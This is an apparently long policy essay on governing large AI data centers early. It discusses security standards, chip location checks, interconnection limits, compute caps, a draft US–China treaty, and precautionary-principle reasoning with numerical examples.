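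Physical security requires the earliest decisions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes Security Level 5, which could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. The first version of the standard concentrates on measures that developers must plan years ahead, including building construction and hardware purchases. In *Security*, a May 2025 conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that her task force wanted American AI companies to have the option of this protection within three years. A typical US site ordered in late 2026 would open after that target date, so its designers already have reason to allow for Security Level 5.

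The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do too little to protect checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that developers save in case a run fails. The standards also rarely require enough protection against signals that leak from equipment, except at classified sites. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a security guideline for AI data centers and invited comments until 25 September 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the guideline may shape what federal agencies require when they buy services. A permitting office could adopt such a standard instead of writing its own, but it would still need specialists to check the plans.

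An authority could also require the owner to power a data center in stages. If Abilene's owner had needed permission to power each of its eight buildings, the authority could have held back the later ones until it had seen a training plan. But the first building alone could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as Grok 4's training run used. Waiting would also be expensive, because each idle building would contain about $2.7 billion of servers and networking by Epoch AI's cost estimates, unless the owner knew the schedule early enough to postpone delivery. A utility could enforce the stages at a site that depended on the grid, but at a site with its own turbines, the authority would have to write them into the turbines' permits.

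Other conditions would apply to the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain how a chip could prove where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs the message with a secret key that belongs to it alone and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

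maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. The chip is usually much closer, because signals in cables travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and seldom in a straight line. Each server's measurement gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. If a reply is too slow to show that the chip is inside the permitted area, the authority can treat the chip as missing.

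This check would show whether chips approved for one site had moved to another, but not what they were computing. Researchers have studied the method extensively with other devices, but O'Gara and colleagues say it is still unclear how accurate it would be for AI chips in different regions, how many false alarms it would raise and whether it could handle millions of chips. The method may also conflict with good security, since some developers want to disconnect their most sensitive clusters from the internet.

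Another mechanism measures and limits how many chips can work together. Training a frontier model requires very fast connections among thousands of chips. In the simpler design, the manufacturer assembles chips into a fixed group that exchanges data quickly internally but only slowly with anything outside. In the more flexible design, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect to it and connects to only a set number of others. Only a regulator or another trusted body can change that number. An authority could approve a new site to run inference on small groups of chips, then raise the limit after reviewing a training plan. It would not have to predict how the chips would be used when the owner ordered them.

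This second design is further from use than the location check. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt the data it exchanges with a server's main processor, but the faster links between chips would probably need similar hardware. Researchers have not settled whether the chips, the network switches or the management software should enforce the limit. They also need a secure way to replace broken chips, which are common in large clusters. If developers learn to train models with less communication between chips, the limit will restrain them less.

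An inspector could instead check a whole cluster from outside, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. Equipment on the link between the data center and the internet would record the time of all traffic and its hash, a short code calculated from the data that changes if the data change. The inspector could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matched the recorded codes. This would presumably be easier if the site were designed to route all traffic through a few links. The method does not address undeclared clusters.

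### Building controls in or adding them later

Supporters of early review might argue that controls cost less to build in than to add later, but no published figures appear to compare the two. O'Gara and colleagues expect hardware mechanisms to add some cost, but think the percentage increase could plausibly be small because leading AI chips are already so expensive. They don't estimate the cost of building controls in or of adding them later.

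The evidence on timing partly favours adding controls later. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a major change to a chip's design could take several years to reach production, while developers keep installing chips without it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure on-chip monitoring, though less secure versions might take only months. They think replacing old chips with new ones might then take four years, while modifying existing chips could take one or two if governments already knew where the chips were.

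A developer that orders chips for one site cannot redesign them, but it could agree to accept extra equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a device that would detect tampering and disable noncompliant chips. Inspectors could attach it to existing chips or add it to new ones on their way to a data center. For chips, the useful condition at the infrastructure stage may therefore be to leave enough space, cooling and access for such equipment. Walls and shielding are part of the building, so this argument does not apply to them.

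Reliability matters as much as price. If each chip's sensor mistakenly shut it down once every ten years, a site with 400,000 chips would have about 110 false shutdowns a day. O'Gara and colleagues also note that a sealed case around a chip could trap heat and prevent repairs.

### Faster permits in return for conditions

Companies may accept conditions willingly if they get something in return. *Special Compute Zones*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that the European Union designate zones where a data center would receive all its approvals within 180 days. Permits in Europe now often take more than 48 months. Officials would study the environmental effects of building in a zone beforehand, and each project would then have to meet a published checklist that limits noise and water use, for example. If officials did not object in time, construction could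 begin.

The zones would have three levels of security. Most commercial services would need only ordinary protection. Sites that train large models would also have to run a network that trusts no user or device by default and hire experts to try to break in. Sites for critical public or national security work would also need protection built into the hardware and staff vetted by intelligence agencies. The European Commission would decide which uses needed the higher levels, after consulting member states and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

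An official could apply this checklist without forecasting what a model will be able to do, but the security level depends on how the owner will use the site. A company that built for ordinary customers and later wanted to train a large model would have to upgrade its security. An authority could avoid that problem by requiring the middle level at every site above a certain size, though some sites would then have more protection than they need.

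Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW US site about $550 million, so owners might accept expensive security requirements in exchange for faster permits. But faster permits also bring more compute sooner, and better security does not limit what a company trains. Automatic approval favours the applicant whenever the agency is short of staff. American officials also have less to offer, because the federal government has already moved to speed up its permits without asking for AI safety measures in return. Utilities and states can still offer quicker grid connections.

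### Licences for clusters and training runs

Licensing lets an authority refuse permission. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that the physicist Anthony Aguirre later revised, proposes hard caps on AI models. The total compute behind a model's output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and the model could not run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second, at first with quarterly estimates and eventually with cryptographic proof. More capable systems would also need licences, which developers would get by presenting a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe.

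At the efficiency assumed earlier, Abilene would use 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. Its owner could still serve customers or train several smaller models, so the site would keep much of its value. But a company would have less reason to build a site ten times larger for a single training run. Aguirre's caps could therefore influence infrastructure orders even if no official reviewed those orders.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals, four of which give numbers. In the last two columns, Aguirre's speeds apply to a running model and Scher and colleagues' apply to a cluster, so the figures do not all measure the same thing.

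| Proposal | Training regulated above | Training banned above | Speed regulated above | Speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |

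The compute thresholds in the training bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues choose a low threshold because, they say, nobody knows how much training compute would produce a particularly dangerous model. Aguirre's threshold was higher than the compute used to train any model at the time. He concedes that compute is a blunt measure and that only a fairly low cap would be likely to prevent AI capable of disrupting society.

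Any fixed cap also allows more capable models as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, guided by broad capability tests. When a new model matched an older one with less compute, the panel would lower the cap. If methods improved threefold a year, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^26 after two years to have the same effect. A company that ordered a site under the original cap could then use only a ninth of the planned compute to train a model. Regulators could reduce that risk by publishing a schedule of likely reductions, but they would have to forecast progress in methods.

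A cap on compute requires only a general judgement about compute and danger, so officials can apply it to any site. Licences that depend on a model's abilities are harder to apply before the model exists. Aguirre's highest tier, for example, would require quantitative safety guarantees before development, which no developer could provide at the infrastructure stage. An authority could split the decision, licensing the cluster based on its security and ownership, then licensing the training run once a plan existed. Most of the control over model risk would then come from the second decision, which would happen after the early review.

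Chips could enforce such licences themselves. In what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a regulator issues a digital licence for one chip and a set amount of work. The chip checks the regulator's signature, measures its own work and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells licences that unlock certain features of its processors, but research on licensing AI chips has only begun. The regulator would need to be very reliable, since a failure on its side could stop every chip that depended on it.

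### A treaty that could cap chip production

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most restrictive proposal here. A coalition led by the United States and China would require members to put every cluster above the 16-chip threshold into a declared facility within 120 days. Members would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Members would also give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

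Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The Abilene data center could reach 10^24 in about 42 minutes. Its owner could keep running existing models there only while inspectors could verify that no prohibited training was taking place. Otherwise, the chips would have to stay off.

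The draft would allow new data centers, and any limit on total capacity would apply at the chip factories. The United States and China could jointly cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. The cap is meant to prevent a compute overhang that a country could exploit by leaving the agreement. Factories are a practical place to count chips because TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and the supply chain. A cheating country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to respond, but the world would lose the benefits of the AI it already has.

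Officials could apply these rules without predicting what any one site would train, but how quickly the thresholds would have to fall depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the 16-chip threshold would have to drop below one chip within three years. They therefore want to restrict AI research too and check compliance through interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that better methods improve efficiency on small clusters by no more than about 1.5-fold a year, the threshold would still be nearly five chips after three years, and the case for restricting research so soon would be weaker.

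Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign such a treaty. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find. For both reasons, they suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### Surveillance, trade secrets and incumbents

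People who distrust government monitoring of chips can cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to let government agencies listen to voice communications after establishing their authority to do so. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses prevented its wide adoption. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a regulator with too much information about AI chips could gain excessive power over companies and the public. They recommend narrow measurements, such as total compute or location, that do not expose models or data. They also note that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so the rules would leave nearly all computers unaffected.

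How well that reply works depends on the measure. A register of clusters with 100,000 chips would cover a few companies, whose buildings are already visible from space. Scher and colleagues' treaty would track researchers as well as chips, and they admit that a government could abuse those powers. They respond that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every mental task, in the hands of one to ten individuals. Only readers who think superintelligence is a serious prospect will find this persuasive.

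Companies have less to hide at the infrastructure stage than later. No training code exists yet, so a register could expose only facts such as the site's size, opening date and tenants, many of which companies already share with local officials under nondisclosure agreements. Under the draft treaty, developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would work under supervision and could not take storage devices away, but an American company would still have to show its methods to Chinese officials. O'Gara and colleagues add that the fear of leaks alone could push developers to race harder.

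Early review could also protect companies that have already built data centers. If security conditions applied only to new sites, the owners of Abilene and Colossus would avoid costs that future competitors had to pay. A government could give existing sites a deadline to meet the same standard, but this would require retrofits, and nobody has published their cost. High thresholds would spare small developers, but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. A moratorium or a cap on total capacity would be hardest on newcomers. Aguirre's caps would not have that effect, because they apply to each model separately and the developers with the largest models would reach them first.

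## Is precaution justified when so little is known?

A register of large clusters is easy to justify because it costs little and lets every project go ahead. Refusing a site, delaying it or capping its compute is harder to justify, because the losses are certain and nobody can measure the danger. Supporters of these restrictions usually appeal to the precautionary principle, but governments and philosophers have written many versions of it, which lead to different decisions about the same data center.

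Most versions of the precautionary principle have three parts, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls a "tripod". According to a review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a harm condition sets the kind of damage that matters, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence officials need, and the third part is the precaution itself, such as a ban, a postponement or further study. If a technology meets both conditions, officials ought to take the precaution.

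The knowledge condition causes most of the difficulty here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses three standard terms for how much a decision-maker knows. Under "risk", people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under "uncertainty", they know the outcomes but have no useful probabilities, and under "ignorance", they may not have a complete list of outcomes. Someone reviewing a gigawatt data center is between uncertainty and ignorance. They can list dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons but can't give useful probabilities for them, and the future model might also bring a danger that nobody has thought of.

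### Rio and Wingspread

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, agreed in 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They can still decline to act for another reason, such as expense.

The principle is about the environment, so applying it to an AI model is an argument by analogy. The harm condition fits well enough, since nobody can recall every copy of a leaked model. The phrase "cost-effective" is harder to apply. Strong physical security probably qualifies, because designers can add it for a small part of a site's price and it makes theft harder whatever the model turns out to be. Refusing to approve the site probably doesn't qualify. A 100-megawatt US data center is worth about $10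 billion to its owner, by the Carnegie estimate given earlier, and an official cannot say what the public would gain in return for that loss if the developer might train the same model elsewhere.

Under Principle 14 of the declaration, states should cooperate to discourage companies from moving activities to other countries if those activities cause severe environmental degradation or "are found to be harmful to human health". Principle 14 therefore requires a finding of harm, which Principle 15 does not. So a country that refused a data center purely as a precaution could not cite Principle 14 when asking Canada or Finland to refuse the same project.

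About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version in 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity poses any threat to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent and requires an open, democratic decision process that includes people who might be affected and examines every alternative, including no action.

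A developer could meet that burden for water or noise, but it could not prove that a model it has not designed will be safe. Under a demanding standard of proof, every large site would fail and the review would amount to a ban. Under a lenient one, the developer might only have to prove that the building is secure and that inspectors will see its training plans. The statement doesn't set the standard, which would largely determine the review's effect. It is also unclear who should carry the burden. QTS is building the campus in Cedar Rapids, but the company that trains models there may be a tenant that QTS has not yet named.

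The Wingspread Statement's procedural requirements are easier to apply, because they don't depend on a forecast of the model. The council vote in Beaver Dam would fail the requirement of openness, because the other party was a shell company. An examination of alternatives could compare the proposed site with a smaller one, or with one that opens in stages. Including everyone who might be affected is harder, because a data center's water use affects its neighbours, but a dangerous model could affect everyone in the world.

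### Avoiding the worst case

Some philosophers treat precaution as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, usually maximin, which tells you to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two options, one worth 7 or 6 depending on circumstances and the other worth 15 or 5. Under maximin you would take the first, giving up a chance of 15 to raise the worst outcome from 5 to 6.

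The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls.

| Gardiner's condition | A gigawatt data center |
|---|---|
| Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure | Met, for a catastrophe caused by a future model |
| The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees | Disputed |
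| The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes | Met, if the danger is real |
| The outcomes are realistic | Met for abilities that have begun to appear in tests; disputed for loss of human control |

People disagree most about the condition on gains. Someone who expects AI to produce new medicines cares a great deal about those gains, while someone who thinks no medicine could make up for human extinction may consider them irrelevant. Gardiner's examples are buying insurance, where he thinks the conditions plainly hold, and climate change, where he thinks people mostly disagree about whether they hold. The dispute over AI looks similar to the one over climate change, because two people could accept his rule in full and still disagree about whether it applies to the data center in Abilene.

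Maximin also assumes that one option guarantees a tolerable minimum, but refusing a single data center guarantees very little. For illustration, suppose a catastrophe counts as −100 and the site's benefits as +10.

| | Danger only if this site opens | Danger whether or not it opens | No danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −90 | −90 | +10 |
| Refuse | 0 | −100 | 0 |

Under maximin, the cautious choice is to build, because the worst outcome of building is −90 and the worst outcome of refusing is −100. In the worst outcome of refusing, the catastrophe happens anyway and the public also loses the benefits.

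A related rule, minimax regret, leads to the opposite answer. Regret is the gap between what you got and the best you could have got in the same circumstances. The government's regret could reach 90 if it builds but only 10 if it refuses, so under this rule it should refuse. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer this rule for precaution, partly because it can support a protective measure that might not work. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

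If the main countries adopted a common limit, a refused project could not go ahead elsewhere. That would remove the middle column, so the worst outcome of refusing would be 0 and both rules would favour refusal. Worst-case reasoning therefore supports a shared limit on many sites much more strongly than it supports refusing a single site.

Neither rule uses probabilities. If a government is willing to estimate them, refusal has the higher expected value in this example when

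probability that this site makes the difference > benefits of the site ÷ harm of the catastrophe

With the numbers above, the threshold is 10 percent. If the catastrophe's harm were a thousand times the site's benefit, the threshold would be 0.1 percent.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two attitudes that could lead someone to give the worst case extra weight. One is ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if a probability is unfavourable when you can't put a sharp number on it. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes more weight in general. The difference matters for early review. An ambiguity-averse official who thinks the probability of the worst case is between 0.1 and 10 percent will act on 10 percent today, but might act on 1 percent after reading a training plan that narrows the range. That official has a reason to wait for the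 plan if waiting would do little harm. A risk-avoiding official would remain cautious even after the probabilities became clear.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong precaution gives no guidance. In the cases that matter, he says, every option creates some risk to health or the environment, including doing nothing. A principle that forbids creating such risks therefore forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

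If officials approve a data center, someone may train a dangerous model there. If they refuse, they may delay a treatment for a disease, push the project to a country with weaker security, or help a less careful rival catch up. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a rival catching up in this way made a catastrophe more likely. Approving the site with conditions leaves some of each risk. A rule against any option that might cause harm would therefore exclude all three.

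Sunstein's target is the strong version of the precautionary principle. *Paralyzing Principle*, another of his articles, published by the Cato Institute, distinguishes it from the weak version by two features: it is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, and it reverses the burden of proof. The Wingspread statement has both features, while the Rio declaration has neither. A government can follow Rio without contradiction, because Rio only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for postponing action.

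Steel tries to defend a stronger version of the precautionary principle. He requires every precaution to be proportional, which involves two tests. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that the principle must favour less costly precautions.

Whether refusing a new data center passes the consistency test depends on the knowledge condition. If the condition is only that nobody has ruled out a catastrophe, the refusal fails, because nobody has ruled out that refusing would cause one too. Suppose officials instead need positive evidence, such as tests in which existing models have begun to show a dangerous ability, together with a site large enough to take that ability further. Some sites would meet this condition. The refusal could then pass, because the evidence that refusing a site would cause a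 catastrophe abroad is much weaker.

Many supporters of early review will not like this defense of precaution, because a knowledge condition strict enough to answer Sunstein's objection also excludes dangers that no model has yet shown. Those include loss of human control, which worries some supporters most.

Precaution also has to be efficient. If checking a training plan later would protect the public as well as refusing the site now, the later check is preferable because it costs less. Anyone who wants to refuse a site therefore has to show that the later check would not work well enough.

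In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein offers weighing costs against benefits as his alternative and as the foundation of a principled approach. Steel replies that cost-benefit analysis can be paralysing too, because it allows a precaution only after someone has shown that its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. He therefore adds a general requirement that governments avoid decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse.

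Steel has a point in the case of AI, because a government can't complete the inequality above without knowing the probability on its left side. But the government can still work out the threshold that the probability would have to reach and argue about whether it does. Few people would claim that the evidence reaches a threshold of 10 percent for a single site, but if the threshold is 0.1 percent, the argument is mostly about how bad a catastrophe would be.

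Steel also lists many historical cases in which a lack of caution led to severe harm, and finds relatively few in which too much caution blocked or delayed a useful technology. This is some evidence for precaution, but useful technologies that nobody developed are rarely recorded. The standard examples of ignored warnings also differ from an order for chips. Asbestos, for instance, was already in use when people began to suspect that it caused lung disease, so they could study it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a warning from tests of an existing model.

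The Notre Dame reviewer also objects that Steel's system can count the same possible harm two or three times, a criticism that applies to any precautionary regime. Scientists may take precaution into account when they assess a danger, regulators choose a decision rule that favours precaution, and governments direct regulators to do so. If a testing laboratory, a regulator and a minister each tripled an estimate to be on the safe side, a 2 percent chance of disaster would become 54 percent. The people who test models should report their honest estimate, with its range, and leave the extra caution to whoever makes the decision.

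### Collingridge's remedy

David Collingridge did not think better forecasting could solve the dilemma named after him. He thought people would always make mistakes with new technology, so they should make decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can fix it quickly at little expense.

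Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistake the "control cost". When nobody can estimate it beforehand, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice is wrong. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, and scrutiny that continues as long as people can still argue about the technology. A single official review at the infrastructure stage would not have satisfied him.

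In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge applied his signs of inflexible technology to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A data center's building and its chips score differently on these signs. The scores below are judgements based on figures for recent sites.

| Sign | Building and power supply | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | High: 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, and longer if the site needs new transmission lines | Medium: about six months for a large order, but four to five years for a new chip factory |
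| Large units | High: one site can draw more than a gigawatt | Low: the owner can divide 400,000 GPUs among many jobs |
| High capital cost | High: about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power | High: about $26 billion including networking, though the owner can resell the chips |
| Special infrastructure | High: substations and liquid cooling | High: they need a suitable building, and only a few factories can make them |

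Later research on large projects supports Collingridge's general worry. In *Big Is Fragile*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016) studied 245 large dams and concluded that unexpected events can ruin big capital investments unusually easily. They consider an investment broken when its benefits fall below its costs. A project with expected benefits 1.2 times its costs breaks if the benefits turn out 17 percent lower than expected. They think it is easier to make a project robust than to predict what might go wrong, which is close to Collingridge's view. They studied financial failure, so their results are not direct evidence about model risk. But the owner of a data center with a thin margin would fight hard against any later rule that stopped it from training models, and a government might well give way.

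The four signs measure how hard it is to undo construction, but for model risk the mistake that needs correcting is a dangerous training run. An operator can stop a run within minutes by cutting the power, and can then use the chips for other work. Once someone has copied the finished weights, nobody can undo the mistake. Collingridge's remedy, followed consistently, therefore requires the most caution just before the weights exist and less when a company orders the building.

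One reason to attach conditions early is that some of them keep later decisions easy to correct. For example, a permit could require the owner to agree in advance that an authority may stop large training runs, or require the building to have room for monitoring equipment. Opening a site in stages would also help a little.

Croy thinks this kind of flexibility is harder to buy than Collingridge admits, because someone has to decide how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be any. Croy also points out that if people really knew nothing, they would have no reason to prefer one path over another.

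Collingridge argued that people can judge how flexible a system is by examining it, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That works unusually well for a data center, since reviewers can find out a lot about its power, its layout and how quickly an operator could shut it down. Part of the cost of precaution is also known, from the Carnegie estimate of what a year's delay costs an owner. Croy replies that this cost is worth paying only if the mistakes it would correct are likely to be severe, and judging that takes some ability to predict.

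Croy's own, more modest proposal is that developers of a new technology should always include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, though not every option has to be easy to correct. In AI, a government could require the few largest sites to open in stages and accept inspection, and leave the hundreds of smaller ones alone. It would still have to believe, at least roughly, that larger sites are more dangerous, but it wouldn't need a forecast for each site.

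### What a warning about one site is worth

Suppose companies propose 20 large data centers of similar size, and a dangerous training run will take place at 2 of them. Before any review, each site has a 10 percent chance of being one of the two. A reviewer studies the plans and flags 55 percent of the dangerous sites and 50 percent of the others, which is slightly better than tossing a coin. On average the reviewer flags 1.1 dangerous sites and 9 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged site is dangerous is

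1.1 ÷ (1.1 + 9) = 10.9 percent

The flag raises the probability by less than one percentage point. For comparison, the bottom row of this table gives the results for a reviewer who has seen the training plans and flags 90 percent of the dangerous sites and 10 percent of the others.

| Review | Dangerous sites flagged | Harmless sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is dangerous | Chance that an unflagged site is dangerous |
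|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the infrastructure stage | 1.1 of 2 | 9 of 18 | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| With training plans | 1.8 of 2 | 1.8 of 18 | 50% | 1.2% |

All of these rates are assumptions, because no one has tested how well reviewers can pick out dangerous sites at either stage. The infrastructure-stage reviewer's rate is so low because most of the information that would distinguish the 20 sites doesn't exist yet. All of them are large enough for a frontier training run. The owner's identity might help, but Colossus changed users two years after it was built. If the 20 proposals included some small sites, the reviewer could do better by ignoring those, but a size threshold in the law would do the same without a reviewer.

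If a site has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before review, a flag raises that chance to 50 percent only if the reviewer flags dangerous sites at nine times the rate of harmless ones. The reviewer in the example flags dangerous sites at 1.1 times the rate of harmless ones.

An authority that refused every flagged site would block about ten projects and still approve 0.9 dangerous ones on average. Blocking ten projects at random would let through an average of 1. Even that small advantage assumes that the developer of a blocked site gives up, when it could try to rent one of the roughly ten approved sites for the same training run.

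Judging sites one at a time therefore adds almost nothing, and the realistic alternatives treat all large sites alike. If all 20 had to meet the same security standard, it would cover both dangerous sites, and ten sites would be secured for each dangerous one. Applying the standard only to flagged sites would lower that number to 9.2, which is 8 percent fewer, but would miss nearly half of the danger. A cap on total compute would also spare officials from guessing which sites were dangerous. They would have to decide how much compute is too much, which is still difficult but requires one judgement instead of twenty.

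### Acting now or waiting for a training plan

One reason to act early is that a company loses far less money if it gives up a site before the servers arrive than if it has to leave the servers idle.

Installed compute also leaves less time to respond later. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take almost five months on 100,000 H100s. Abilene could finish it in about two weeks, and Meta's Hyperion, if it reaches its planned size, in about four days. Inspectors who discovered a secret run of that size at Hyperion would therefore have about four days at most to respond. Similarly, in Gan's model of rival countries, a cheating country catches up faster the more compute it has accumulated.

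More chips also mean more copies of a finished model can run at once. If someone stole a dangerous model or a developer released one, a check before training could no longer help, but a limit on compute would at least restrict how many copies could run.

Supporters of waiting can answer that building a data center doesn't commit anyone to training a model there. An owner can use the whole site for inference, and Anthropic intended to use Colossus 1 mainly for that. Chips that could train a dangerous model can also run models that search for new drugs, or experiments on keeping AI under human control, and a limit on construction would restrict all of these uses. A reviewer who waited for the training plan would know far more, and could refuse one training run without stopping the site's other work.

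The earlier inequality can be extended to compare the two. If a later check exists, refusing the site only makes a difference when the check would have failed:

chance of a dangerous run × share of such runs that the later check misses > benefits of the site ÷ harm of the catastrophe

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the data center will be used for a dangerous training run, and a later check would miss one such run in five. The chance of a dangerous run going undetected is then 2 percent. If a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as the data center is good, refusing permission to build is justified only when the risk is above 5 percent. Without the later check, the risk would be 10 percent and the government should refuse. With the check, it should let the company build.

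For people who think a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad, the threshold is only 0.1 percent. They should still favour refusal unless the check misses fewer than one dangerous run in a hundred, which is a lot to expect of a new inspection system. This may be the best reply that supporters of early refusal have, and it doesn't depend on judging sites accurately.

But at such small probabilities, the side effects of refusal matter as much as its purpose. If nine out of ten refused developers trained the same model elsewhere, the gain would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.2. If refusal also raised the danger from a rival by 0.2 points, it would achieve nothing. Nobody can measure differences that small, so a milder form of Sunstein's objection still applies. The government doesn't know enough to work out whether refusal would do more good than harm. A limit that applied in every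 major country would lose much less of its benefit to relocation and rivals.

The case for early review therefore rests on the fact that a check before training can't reduce the amount of compute that already exists. If the check fails or a government abandons it, developers can use all of that compute at once. Only a limit on construction or chips deals with this, and for the reasons above it would have to be a general limit, not a series of refusals.

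A check before training also comes too late to change the building. Shielding and a network that sends all traffic through a few monitored links belong in the original design, and without them the later check may miss more training runs. If requiring these features reduced the share of missed runs from one in five to one in twenty, the left side of the inequality would fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and the company could still build.

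The owner's consent is also easier to get early. A company that wants a permit or a grid connection has a reason to accept inspections, and it can account for the risk of refusal when it decides how much to spend. A government can still require inspections by law after the site opens, but it will face objections from an owner that has already spent the money and from customers who rely on the site.
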